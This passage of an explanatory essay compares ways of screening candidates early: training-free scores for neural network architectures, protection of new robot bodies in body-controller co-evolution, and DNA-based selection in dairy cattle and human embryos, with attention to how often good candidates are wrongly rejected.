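For example, a swimmer with four neurons might see a predator in one scene and food in another. If its codes are 1100 and 1011, only one neuron is in the same state both times. The table has 4 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15 and the score is 2.7. A second swimmer with codes 1100 and 1101 has three neurons in the same state, which gives a determinant of 16 − 9 = 7 and a score of 1.9. The program would keep the first swimmer even if it approached predators, because the score measures only whether the network distinguishes the two scenes.

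The choice of images mattered little, and even random noise gave much the same trend. Mellor and colleagues conclude that the score captures something about the architecture itself.

They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the score agreed with trained accuracy. Tau is the share of network pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly. In NAS-Bench-201, tau was between 0.55 and 0.61 on three image datasets, so the score ordered about four in five pairs correctly. In NAS-Bench-101, tau was 0.29, so it ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these figures come from samples of 1,000 networks.

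Mellor and colleagues also used the score to choose one NAS-Bench-201 network from 100 random ones, discarding the other 99 without training them. The chosen network averaged 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The best of the 100 averaged 93.8%, and a network picked at random averaged 86.6%. Choosing by score therefore appears to achieve most of the possible gain over picking at random. Much of that gain probably came from avoiding very inaccurate networks, since the random picks had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points and must have included some.

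### Scoring a network by its connections

*SynFlow* needs no images at all. Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, designed it to decide which connections to delete from an untrained network. In a simple layered network, the importance of a connection with strength w is:

importance = (total strength of paths leading to it) × |w| × (total strength of paths leading on from it)

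The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its connections, ignoring minus signs. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a score for a whole network by summing the importance of all its connections.

Suppose a light sensor reaches a motor neuron through two intermediate neurons, A and B. The connections through A have strengths of 2 and 3, so the path has a strength of 6, which is also the importance of each connection. The connections through B have strengths of −1 and 0.5, so each has an importance of 0.5. The network's score is the sum of these importances, 6 + 6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 13. If no path led from the sensor to the motor neuron, the score would be zero. SynFlow could therefore detect the fault that Claret and colleagues suspected in their stuck runs without running any networks.

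But it would miss other faults. In the HyperNEAT example, changing one sign in the genome produced a swimmer that headed towards light instead of away from it. The two swimmers' connections differ only in sign, so SynFlow gives both a score of exactly 5. This is harmless in architecture search, because training will change the connections anyway, but it would be a serious flaw in a screen for animals born with instincts.

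Abdelfattah and colleagues compared SynFlow with trained accuracy in several families. They used Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks:

| Family and task | Networks in family | Correlation with trained result | Share of the best tenth that SynFlow ranked in its top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, three image sets | 15,625 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 44% to 50% |
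| NAS-Bench-101, images | 423,624 | 0.37 | 23% |
| NAS-Bench-NLP, language | about 14,000 | 0.34 | 22% |
| NAS-Bench-ASR, speech | 8,242 | 0.40 | 15% |

Picking a tenth of the networks at random would catch 10% of the best tenth. Even in the most favourable family, a screen that kept the highest-scoring tenth would discard at least half of the best networks. The bell-curve model from the earlier calculation predicts that this screen would catch about 51% of the best networks in NAS-Bench-201 and 26% in NAS-Bench-101, so it overestimates the screen's performance only slightly here.

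Ranking good networks against each other was harder than separating them from bad ones. Among the top 10% of networks, SynFlow's correlation fell to 0.14 in NAS-Bench-101 and to between 0.18 and 0.55 in NAS-Bench-201. Several other proxies had negative correlations among these top networks.

In the test closest to early screening in an evolving population, Abdelfattah and colleagues took 1,000 networks, listed all the networks one change away from each, and recorded how often the most accurate network in each group had the highest SynFlow score. In NAS-Bench-201, with about 25 networks in each group, this happened about a third of the time, compared with 4% for a random choice. It happened 12% of the time in NAS-Bench-101 and 10% in the speech family, where chance would give nearly 8%.

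They also measured how many networks evolution had to train before it reached 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Without a proxy, it had to train 139. When SynFlow chose the starting population from 1,000 random networks, the number fell to 115. It fell to 71 with 3,000 networks to choose from, and to 25 with the whole family of 15,625. In the last case, the program scored 625 networks for each one it trained, but this reduced the number trained by a factor of only 5.6. No programmer could score every possible animal genome, so the smaller savings are more realistic.

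### Counting does almost as well

Two much simpler scores are the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly connection strengths) and the number of arithmetic operations the network needs to process one image. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) compared 13 scores, including these two counts, on 44,798 networks across 28 combinations of network family and task. The two best overall were Mellor and colleagues' score and the operation count. Two well-known scores that did well in NAS-Bench-201 did worse on average than simple counting in the other families.

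*GreenMachine* (2024) gives a closer comparison between SynFlow and parameter count. In one set of tests on networks with different wiring, SynFlow's correlation with CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.53 and parameter count's was 0.52. On a harder set of images, the correlations were 0.50 for SynFlow and 0.39 for parameter count.

One reason counting does so well is that many of the sophisticated scores partly measure size. *DAS* (2022) separates Mellor and colleagues' score into two components, the network's ability to distinguish inputs and its number of on-off units. If a mutation duplicated each of the four neurons in the swimmer that scored 2.7, the numbers in the table would double, the determinant would rise from 15 to 60, and the score would rise to 4.1, even though the copies would not help the swimmer tell predators from food.

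In Krishnakumar and colleagues' NAS-Bench-101 sample, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.74 with Mellor and colleagues' score but only 0.09 with accuracy. Like the earlier screen that counted embryos' nerve cells, a screen using this score would favour larger brains even if they worked no better, which is a problem if larger brains are more likely to be sentient.

Correcting for size helps only up to a point. Krishnakumar and colleagues reduced SynFlow's bias toward building blocks with more operations, and its correlation with CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.71. When they removed the bias almost entirely, the correlation fell to 0.64, because larger blocks tend to be better.

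### When the task changes

A score that works on one task can fail on another. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that all the proxies did poorly on average on two visual tasks, reconstructing an image and working out the layout of a room. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that an earlier version of Mellor and colleagues' score had a correlation of 0.56 with performance in the language family but −0.37 in the speech family. Screening speech networks with it could have been worse than choosing at random, and discovering this would have required training some of them.

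Training a small sample of networks can also make the score much more accurate. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 100 random NAS-Bench-201 networks and used it to predict the accuracy of 1,000 others. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the true results when it used only descriptions of the architectures, and 0.91 when it also used the 13 proxies. For simulated animals, improving the screen this way would require 100 more animals to live to maturity, and others whenever the task changed enough to make the model obsolete.

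Combining proxies doesn't always help, however. *AZ-NAS* (2024) reports that several common ones, including SynFlow and the parameter count, made some combinations worse.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Newer proxies are more accurate, but researchers haven't settled on one that works everywhere. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) introduced scores with correlations of up to about 0.55 on NAS-Bench-101, compared with 0.41 for Mellor and colleagues' score. The paper still recommends a vote among several proxies for large families.

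In *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) give each neuron an on-off code that lists which images turned it on, rather than giving each image a code that lists which neurons it turned on. The score is the number of different codes. An exact copy of a neuron has the same code as the original, so it does not raise the score. Larger networks still usually score higher, and they offer an optional correction that favours networks near a chosen size.

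The score correlated at 0.93 with CIFAR-10 accuracy in one large family of image networks. For 500 small language networks built as *Transformers*, the type that also underlies chatbots, the correlation was 0.71. An evolutionary search guided by the score found a competitive image network in about six minutes on one processor, whereas an earlier evolutionary search that trained every candidate took about 3,150 processor-days.

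If the bell-curve model held, a correlation of 0.93 would make early screening very effective. But Peng and colleagues also list unreliable correlations and poor transfer between tasks as weaknesses of earlier proxies, and the correlation on language was 0.71, so the best figure doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks. Recent attempts at better scores include *InTrain* (2026) and *ZAPS* (2026). *Searching with Sparse Histories* (2026) combines proxies with incomplete records of earlier searches on other tasks.

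### Building a brain without running it

A simulated brain can be complete before it has ever been active, as were the brains of the creatures that Sims's program rejected before simulation. Breeders cannot examine an animal's brain in this state, because it is active while it develops. Simulation therefore allows a later cut-off stage than any embryo does, since a program can evaluate the adult's entire nervous system and reject it without ever switching it on.

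Zero-cost proxies differ in how much of this advantage they keep:

| What the program does | Scores that need it | What happens in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the structure | Parameter count, SynFlow | No input reaches it |
| Runs one batch | Mellor and colleagues' score, Peng and colleagues' score | Each image passes through once, and nothing changes |
| Runs a life | Trained accuracy | It processes millions of images and learns from them |

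Full training on CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201 takes 200 passes through 25,000 images, so the network is shown an image five million times. Mellor and colleagues' score uses 128 images, about 39,000 times fewer. Some other proxies also calculate how changing each connection would affect the network's errors on the batch, but they don't make the changes, so the network learns nothing. This doesn't settle whether such a brief run could matter morally, but a programmer who wanted to avoid it could use SynFlow.

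SynFlow is less clear-cut in practice, because programs usually calculate it by sending a signal made entirely of ones through a copy of the network in which every connection is positive. Tanaka and colleagues measure the computation it requires in these passes. For a simple layered network, multiplying the tables of connection strengths gives the same score. The altered copy also isn't the creature's brain, since it has no connections that suppress activity.

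A score that needs no data may still require running the network. Krishnakumar and colleagues list Zen-Score as data-independent, but Peng and colleagues explain that it averages the network's responses to random inputs. A programmer would have to check how each score works instead of relying on the label "data-independent".

Two features of animal brains would make the distinction harder to keep. Animal brains are full of loops, so a single input could keep circulating for a long time, whereas in an image network the signal passes once from the first layer to the last. And if a simulated brain needs activity to form its wiring, as some of Plantec and colleagues' networks do, it can't be finished without being run.

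### Good architecture and a good animal

Mellor and colleagues limit their claims to one type of image-classification network, and most of the later evidence also concerns images. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) notes that proxies designed for images did much worse on language and speech.

Accuracy is also a narrower target than an animal's fitness. An image classifier starts with random connections, learns everything from examples, and only has to sort images into fixed categories. An animal may inherit much of its behaviour, and it has to find food, control its body and cope with other animals that are also evolving. A proxy could estimate how well the animal's brain is suited to learning, which is only one part of its fitness.

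The candidates in these benchmarks are also unusually alike, because all the networks in a family share a skeleton that people designed to work. When Abdelfattah and colleagues scored about 50 to 200 well-known networks of many different designs, the early version of Mellor and colleagues' score failed, although it had done well in NAS-Bench-201. They suggest it is better at comparing networks of similar layout and size. In an evolving population, it might therefore rank siblings reasonably well but give misleading results when a new lineage with a very different brain appears.

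## Robot bodies judged before their controllers have adapted

A new lineage can also get a misleadingly low score when a program evolves robot bodies and controllers together. The program tests a new body with a controller that evolved for the old one, the robot performs badly, and the program discards a body that might have turned out better than its parent's once the controller had adapted.

In these experiments, the program tests every robot in full but still judges its body too early. The body's early score is its performance with the inherited controller, while its mature fitness is its performance with a controller that has had time to adapt to it.

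### Why the search settles on early bodies

Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, give the example of a four-legged robot whose hip muscles pull just hard enough to swing each leg forward. If a mutation makes the legs longer, the robot could take longer strides and walk faster with a suitable controller. But the inherited controller uses the same force as before, which no longer moves the legs properly, so the robot scores worse than its parent and the program removes it.

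The more closely a controller fits its body, the more a change to the body disrupts the controller. Eventually almost every new body scores worse than the old one. The search then stops finding new shapes long before it has found the best one, a problem researchers call *premature convergence*.

Cheney and colleagues studied this problem in soft robots made of up to 125 cubes, each either muscle or passive tissue. One CPPN, the kind of formula that HyperNEAT uses as a genome, laid out the body, and a second set the timing of each muscle's contractions. The score was the number of cube lengths the robot travelled in 20 cycles of contraction. In each generation, the program made 25 mutants, changing either the body or the controller, and then cut the population from 50 back to 25. In the best runs of the ordinary method, the overall body shape hardly changed after generation 50 of 5,000.

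### Protecting new bodies

Their remedy was to record each body's age, meaning the number of generations since its last mutation. The program removes a robot only if another one travels farther *and* has a body of the same age or younger. For example:

1. A robot covers 30 cube lengths, and its body has not changed for 40 generations.
2. A mutation lengthens its legs. The new robot covers only 18, but its body's age is zero, so its parent can't displace it.
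3. Over the next 25 generations, mutations improve the controllers of both lineages.
4. The long-legged robots now cover 33 and the short-legged ones 31. The long-legged body is better and younger, so the program removes the short-legged one.

Cheney and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times with this rule and 30 times without it. Protection might have helped merely by keeping the population varied, so they also tried protecting new controllers instead of new bodies:

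| | No protection | New controllers protected | New bodies protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best robot | 21.7 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| Times a new body started out worse than its parent's and later overtook it | 1.4 | 1.3 | 76.7 |

Protecting bodies increased the distance by 47%, while protecting controllers made no significant difference, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. The first score was also misleading, since each of the roughly 77 bodies that later overtook others looked like a failure at first.

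Protecting only bodies that have changed substantially can work better than protecting every changed body. In a harder version, with neural networks that responded to feedback, the robots covered 13.9 cube lengths without protection and 17.2 when every changed body was protected. They covered 31.3 when the program reset a body's age only after a mutation that changed more than 20% of its cubes. A controller doesn't need to readapt after a trivial change, so resetting the age then presumably protects bodies whose controllers have already had time to adapt.

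### How often good bodies go missing

Bodies might also stop changing because the search has found the best ones. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, tested this by comparing two kinds of controller in flat, grid-shaped soft robots. One was a neural network that evolved along with the body. The other was fixed and made every muscle expand and contract in turn, so it didn't need to adapt when the body changed.

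The fixed controller produced faster robots in all four combinations of body size and terrain. Mertan and Cheney then evolved neural networks to control the bodies that had evolved with it. In three of the four combinations, these robots beat the ones whose bodies and networks had evolved together. The joint search had therefore missed bodies that worked better with neural networks. Evolving new networks for the bodies the joint search found brought no improvement, so poor controllers did not explain its worse results.

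They compare this to the first-mover advantage in business. A body that appears early accumulates improvements to its controller, and a later body has to compete with it before its own controller has improved.

Mertan and Cheney (2025) measured the problem directly in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*. They evolved a controller for every possible body in a small family of robots with at most nine cells, a total of 1,305,840 bodies. Each body went through 300 generations of 20 controllers, so they tested roughly eight billion robots. This let them estimate every body's mature fitness, including that of bodies a search would have discarded.

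They then ranked the bodies after each generation of controller evolution and compared these rankings with the final one. Across all bodies, the ranking settled before the last generation, but among the best 1%, the early rankings were almost uncorrelated with the final one. Some bodies reached a good score after little controller evolution, while others needed much more. Mertan and Cheney cite similar results from robots with rigid bodies.

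With a correlation of zero, choosing among the best bodies at this stage would achieve nothing. Counting muscle cells wouldn't help either, because bodies with the same number varied widely in performance depending on where the cells were.

Mertan and Cheney used these estimates to check the decisions of three search methods, each run 100 times for 10,000 generations. One was the protection rule. Another, age-fitness selection, shelters young lineages from older ones. The third, MAP-Elites, keeps the best robot for each combination of muscle and passive cell counts. The researchers called a body near-optimal if its score was in the top 30% of the range, and only 308 bodies qualified.

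| Method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one cell away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness selection | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 | 38 |
| Protection of new bodies | 13 | 57 |

With every method, a mutation to the body lowered the robot's score by significantly more than it lowered the body's potential. All three eliminated promising bodies at high rates throughout evolution. When Mertan and Cheney gave age-fitness selection the estimated mature scores instead, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with a twentieth as many evaluations. The search itself was therefore easy, and the misleading early scores made it hard. (Those mature scores had cost billions of tests, so this is not a practical remedy.)

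Protection produced the best robot of all 300 runs, but overall it did worse here than in the original experiment. Mertan and Cheney suggest this may be because they protected every one-cell change, whereas the original work used a threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiment by Cheney and colleagues also had no threshold and still showed a large benefit. That experiment compared protection with a program that selected only for distance, while the two rival methods here already preserved some variety, so protection had less to add.

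Even a full test can undervalue a body. Mertan and Cheney estimated that, for two of the five best bodies, a controller evolved from scratch had less than a 1% chance of matching the one that had evolved through a series of other bodies. Controlling those earlier bodies may have helped the lineage in a way that direct training did not. Mertan and Cheney found these cases by searching 300 runs that each used twice the computing, so they present this as a possibility that needs more research.

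### Fewer false rejections, but more mature candidates

Protecting late developers reduces false rejections by letting more candidates mature, which conflicts with the aim of early screening. In the protection experiments, a body's controller also matures over generations of descendants, and each improvement is tested in a new robot. Giving controllers 25 generations to adapt to one animal's body would therefore mean creating at least 25 animals.

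But false rejections also increase the number of robots created, because a search that keeps discarding its best bodies has to run longer. Cheney and colleagues' program created 25 robots per generation with or without protection. The protected runs averaged 25.9 cube lengths after 1,000 generations, while the unprotected runs reached only 21.7 after 5,000. The protected runs therefore needed less than a fifth as many robots to do equally well. The later results in the nine-cell family give no reason to expect such a large reduction everywhere.

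The protection rule still removes a new body if another that has had no more time to adapt does better, so not every body gets to mature. Successive halving similarly compares candidates of the same age. The rule corrects the unfair comparison between a new body and an established one, but it can't correct for bodies whose controllers adapt slowly. Mertan and Cheney gave every body the same amount of controller evolution, and their early rankings were still uninformative among the best bodies.

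A more cautious screen could reject only the bodies ranked near the bottom. It would probably lose few good ones, because a large group in the nine-cell family barely moved even after 300 generations, and the ranking of all bodies was more stable than the ranking of the best. The amount of testing it saved would depend on how many poor bodies the program produced.

Another option is to let each robot learn during its own life before judging it. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* reports that robots with a learning period reached in eight generations the speed that took 21 generations without one. If the generations were the same size, that would mean about 60% fewer bodies. Each body went through many more trials, so if those trials belong to one continuous life, learning means fewer, longer lives. Robots with a learning period also did much better for the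 same total number of trials.

The learning period can also delay breeding. *Real-World Robot Evolution* contrasts Cheney and colleagues' rule, which lets a protected robot have offspring immediately, with a scheme that requires robots to finish learning first. The second scheme gives newcomers time to learn and also protects the population from inferior ones. For simulated animals, it would avoid breeding from bodies that later prove poor.

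### Controllers that work in many bodies

Early scores would be more accurate if the controller could already handle a new body. Strgar and Kriegman (2025), in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, trained one controller on more than ten million different soft bodies, which had to cross rough ground towards a light. After this pretraining, robots covered an average of 70% of the distance to the light, even when the controller had not been trained on their bodies.

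Strgar and Kriegman then evolved a population of 8,192 bodies without changing the controller. The program could score each new body immediately, and the population came close to the best possible performance in 100 generations. But the bodies also became more alike, as the program began to fill the population with slight variations on the designs that best suited the shared controller. Pretraining had reduced one kind of false rejection but introduced another, because a body that needed a different style of control would score badly and disappear.

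Adjusting the controller to the current population in every generation prevented this. Diversity increased and performance improved further. Each adjustment took 60 training steps with 8,192 robots per step, which adds about 490,000 short simulations per generation.

Pretraining itself used about 11.5 million bodies for four simulated seconds each, or roughly a year and a half of simulated life in total. It used about 90 times as many robots as one of Cheney and colleagues' runs. If the robots were sentient, pretraining would make sense only if many later searches used the same controller, or if it prevented far more simulated lives than it created.

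Other researchers also reuse control skills. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) describes earlier systems that carried skills over from one body to another to avoid training each body from scratch. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) presents GeCode, a method for designing bodies and controllers together from genes.

Mertan and Cheney's 2024 experiment suggests a simpler way to screen bodies. Its fixed controller had no senses and did not learn, yet bodies selected with it worked well when they later received neural networks. A program could choose bodies using a similarly simple controller, then give only those bodies a complex brain. If the simple controller is not sentient, the rejected bodies would never have belonged to sentient animals.

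This screen would also wrongly reject some bodies. Most of the bodies that had evolved with neural networks couldn't finish the course under the fixed controller. The tasks were also simple locomotion, for which a steady rhythm is enough. A body with good hands or eyes would gain little from them under a controller that can't sense anything.

### Useful traits that move to earlier life

Early scores could also improve as a population evolves, if useful traits start to appear at younger ages. Biologists call one version of this the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes inborn over generations. This happens because selection favours individuals that learn the behaviour more easily, until their descendants need to learn little of it, rather than because experience passes directly into the genes.

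In one protected run of Cheney and colleagues' experiment, the typical score of a newly changed body rose only modestly, from 18.7 to 22.9 over 5,000 generations. The best robots in the protected runs reached an average of 32.0, so much of a good robot's performance still depended on later adaptation.

In *How morphological development can guide evolution*, Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2017) found a much clearer shift. Their soft robots lived for ten seconds. In the developing version, each genome specified a starting and a final size for every cube, and the cubes changed steadily from one to the other during the robot's life. The timing of muscle contractions could change in the same way. In the other version, size and timing both stayed constant.

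Robots that walked covered less than one body length per second, while robots that rolled covered five or six. Evolution found rolling in 25 of 30 runs with development and in 6 of 30 without it. The trait then moved through life in three steps:

1. The first robots to roll did so at the very end of their lives. They walked normally until then and gained a little extra distance by toppling forward. Rolling any earlier would have stopped them from walking for the rest of the test.
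2. Their descendants rolled sooner, because a robot that rolls for longer travels farther.
3. The best robots at the end of the runs rolled from birth.

A score taken after five seconds would have missed the breakthrough to rolling, because the first rollers would still have looked like ordinary walkers. By the end of evolution, the same score would have been very informative. When Kriegman and colleagues froze the final robots in their newborn form, the robots were only slightly slower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

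The rolling bodies also tolerated poor controllers. They kept most of their speed after 1,000 successive random changes to the controller, whereas robots evolved without development usually stopped moving after the first. A program could therefore judge a rolling body fairly accurately before its controller had adapted. But a few changes to the body usually immobilised even the best robots, so a search for further improvements to the body would still produce misleading scores.

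Only body traits became fixed at birth, while the controllers kept changing during life. Kriegman and colleagues argue that evolution fixes a trait early only if that trait makes the robot robust to changes in its other traits. This is discouraging for an animal whose value lies in what its brain learns, because its body might become easy to judge early while its brain did not. Kriegman and colleagues found the same pattern in rigid robots with neural networks, but it did not always help evolution in those robots. Development in their main experiment also followed a fixed course that experience couldn't influence.

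In the rolling experiment, starting earlier earned a higher score. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, evolved jointed robots with up to ten limbs and found that they came to learn faster without any such reward. Each new robot started with a random controller, trained for five million steps, and was scored only on its performance at the end. Within ten generations, the training that the best 100 robots needed to reach a fixed standard had halved. In one lineage, an eighth-generation robot matched the final score of its first-generation ancestor in a fifth of the time and ended up twice as good.

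Gupta and colleagues think this happened because evolution favoured stable, energy-efficient bodies, which are easier to control. In their experiments, energy-efficient robots learned faster and performed better in the end. Stability is particularly interesting for early screening because a program might be able to check whether a body stays upright before switching on the controller.

Faster learning would let a program shorten each test, but it wouldn't necessarily make early rankings more accurate. If every robot learns twice as fast, the order in which they reach a given standard may be no better at predicting which will perform best in the end. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem of immature controllers by fully training about 4,000 bodies per run instead of screening any of them early.

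By contrast, *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* reports that the gap between robots' scores at birth and their scores after learning grew over the generations. A wider gap doesn't by itself make scores at birth useless, because the ranking stays the same if every robot gains equally. Finding out whether the ranking changed would require a sample of robots that had finished learning.

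## Choosing embryos from their DNA in cattle breeding and human genetics

Because bulls give no milk, dairy breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters, which meant waiting for them to grow up, calve and start producing. Since 2009, breeders in North America and France have increasingly chosen bulls by their DNA instead, a method called *genomic selection*. A week-old embryo has the same genome as the adult it would become, so breeders can score an animal at any age with the same accuracy. This makes genomic selection the closest biological counterpart to early screening of simulated animals.

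### Adding up marker effects

Breeders first estimate the effects of many DNA markers in animals whose performance, such as milk yield, they know. They then predict another animal's performance by adding up the effects of the markers it carries. A *marker* is a place in the genome where individuals often differ. It usually doesn't affect milk yield itself, but it lies close to a gene that does, and parents tend to pass on the two together.

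Suppose there are three markers, A, B and C, and each animal has zero, one or two copies of the rarer version of each. Among several thousand recorded cows, those with no copies of A give 8,000 kg of milk a year on average, those with one copy give 8,200 and those with two give 8,400. Each copy of A therefore goes with an extra 200 kg. In the same way, the breeder finds that each copy of B adds 80 kg and each copy of C subtracts 50:

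score = 200 × (copies of A) + 80 × (copies of B) − 50 × (copies of C)

Here are a bull, a cow and two of their embryos:

| | A | B | C | Score (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 1 | 2 | 1 | 310 |
| Cow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| Embryo 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 480 |
| Embryo 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −20 |

Before genomic selection, the best prediction for either embryo was the average of its parents, 230 kg. The markers show that one embryo inherited the better half of its parents' gene variants and the other the worse half.

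Real scores use thousands of markers, often more than there are recorded animals, so ordinary statistics can't estimate all the effects at once. *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps* (Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard, 2001) compared methods for handling this problem in a simulated population with about 50,000 effects to estimate. Keeping only the largest estimated effects gave an accuracy of 0.32, because those estimates were too large. Assuming that every stretch of the genome contributes about equally raised the accuracy to 0.73, even though this was far from true. Allowing some stretches to matter more than others raised it to 0.85.

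Accuracy here means a score's correlation with an animal's true genetic merit, which is higher than its correlation with the animal's actual performance. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*, a study of Korean Holsteins, estimates that genes account for 28% of the variation in milk yield in a cow's first lactation. A score with an accuracy of 0.85 would therefore have a correlation of 0.85 × √0.28 = 0.45 with a cow's own yield. Breeders care more about accuracy, because cows don't pass on the non-genetic influences on their yield to their offspring.

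### What changed in dairy herds

How much better is this than the older methods? Full siblings vary about half as much genetically as the whole population, according to *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping*. Even a breeder who knew both parents' merit perfectly could therefore predict a calf's merit with an accuracy of at most √0.5, or 0.71. Testing daughters is much more accurate. The standard formula, for n daughters by different mothers and a heritability of h², is:

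accuracy = √(n ÷ (n + (4 − h²) ÷ h²))

With 100 daughters and the Korean heritability of 0.28, it gives 0.94. The better marker scores in the 2001 simulation fall between these figures. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that in real herds of North American Holsteins, young bulls' marker scores are also less accurate than daughter tests, but accurate enough to be useful.

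Breeders gave up some accuracy for speed. The United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009, and *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most breedings were to bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. The Korean study also gives the average age of American Holstein parents when their offspring were born:

| | Before genomic selection | Five years after it began |
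|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | about 7 years | about 3 years |
| Fathers of cows | about 7 years | about 5 years |
| Mothers of bulls | about 4 years | about 3 years |
| Mothers of cows | about 4 years | about 3.6 years |

Averaged over the four rows, generations turned over about 1.5 times as fast.

Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared French bulls from before and after the switch to genomic selection. Yearly genetic gain rose by 50% in the Montbéliarde breed, 71% in the Normande and 33% in the Holstein, while generations became shorter by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2. Gain per generation therefore fell, by about a tenth in the first two breeds and by a third in Holsteins. The faster progress came entirely from shorter generations, as did part of the advantage that Marulanda and colleagues found in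 wheat.

Faster breeding reduces genetic variety. Average inbreeding in North American Holsteins, measured as the share of the genome in long stretches where both copies match, rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016.

Breeders commonly score a calf from its DNA just after birth, when a rejected bull already exists, so scoring does not necessarily spare any animals. They can also score embryos. They produce many sibling embryos in the laboratory, calculate their scores the same way, and transfer only the best ones to cows, leaving out those with known lethal defects. The rejected embryos are about a week old and have no nerve cells.

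### How a score goes out of date

A marker tracks a gene only while the two are inherited together. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange pieces, and sometimes they break between the marker and the gene. After enough generations, many animals with marker A will no longer have the high-yield gene beside it. Selection also changes how common each gene is. Some of the accuracy comes from markers revealing which families an animal belongs to, and those family ties weaken with every generation.

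*Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* tested how long a DNA marker score stays accurate in laying hens. The score was fitted and then checked on five later generations, with about 306 birds in each. The accuracy of pedigree predictions should be multiplied by √0.5 each generation, leaving 18% of the original after five, and it declined as expected. The marker score kept more of its accuracy but still dropped substantially in the first generation.

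The 2001 simulation was more encouraging. According to Daetwyler, Villanueva and colleagues, accuracy fell only slightly over later generations without new records. But in later simulations, accuracy fell much faster when breeders chose parents by the score than when they chose them at random. Refitting every generation largely prevents this loss, as the simulated fish breeding showed.

Distance between breeds causes the same problem as distance in time. Marker A might lie next to the high-yield version of a gene in one breed and the low-yield version in another, so a score developed in the first breed would favour the wrong animals in the second. Similarly, Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* says that human scores for height and IQ work considerably worse in non-European populations. If several lineages evolve separately in a simulation, each would probably need its own score.

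### Choosing among human embryos

In humans, a marker score is called a *polygenic score*. Fertility clinics can already read an embryo's DNA from a few cells. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) asked how much parents would gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score.

The researchers couldn't wait for real embryos to grow up, so they simulated embryos from the DNA of adults. For height, they used 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples. For IQ, they paired participants from a study of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples. They generated 10 or 50 embryos per couple by mixing the parents' chromosomes as reproduction does, then compared the top score among each couple's embryos with the average.

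The result follows from the breeders' selection formula with one change. Because the scores of siblings have only half the population's variance, the gain shrinks by a factor of √2:

gain = i × r × σ ÷ √2

A typical treatment cycle gives five usable embryos, and the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

| | Height | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| People studied to build the score | about 700,000 | about 235,000 |
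| Variance explained (r²) | 24.3% | 4.3% |
| Correlation (r) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 6 cm | 15 points |
| Gain from the best of five | 2.4 cm | 2.6 points |

Karavani and colleagues report that choosing the top-scoring embryo gains about 2.5 cm of height or 2.5 IQ points. With ten embryos, their simulations gave about 3 cm or 3 points. They say that even 1,000 embryos would yield only about 1.7 times as much as ten. That figure comes from a rough formula. The exact expectation for a bell curve is 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for 100 times as many embryos. A better score can help more than extra embryos, since one that explained twice as much of the variation in height would raise the gain from 3 cm to 4.2 cm.

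The researchers also had data on 28 large families with almost ten grown children each on average, so they could treat the children as embryos and count false rejections directly. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five. A screen that kept only the top scorer would therefore have rejected the tallest child in three families out of four. Picking at random would have done worse, finding the tallest in perhaps one family in eight or nine.

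Even a near-perfect score would leave the outcome uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the score and the parents' IQs together capture everything genes contribute. The best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and a roughly one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

### Why siblings are harder to rank

Besides the halved variance, polygenic scores can predict trait differences less accurately between siblings than between unrelated people. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* reports how strongly the difference in two people's scores correlated with the difference in their traits. For body mass index, the correlation was 0.35 for unrelated pairs and 0.27 for siblings. For educational attainment, it fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so about two thirds of the apparent predictive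 power disappeared within families.

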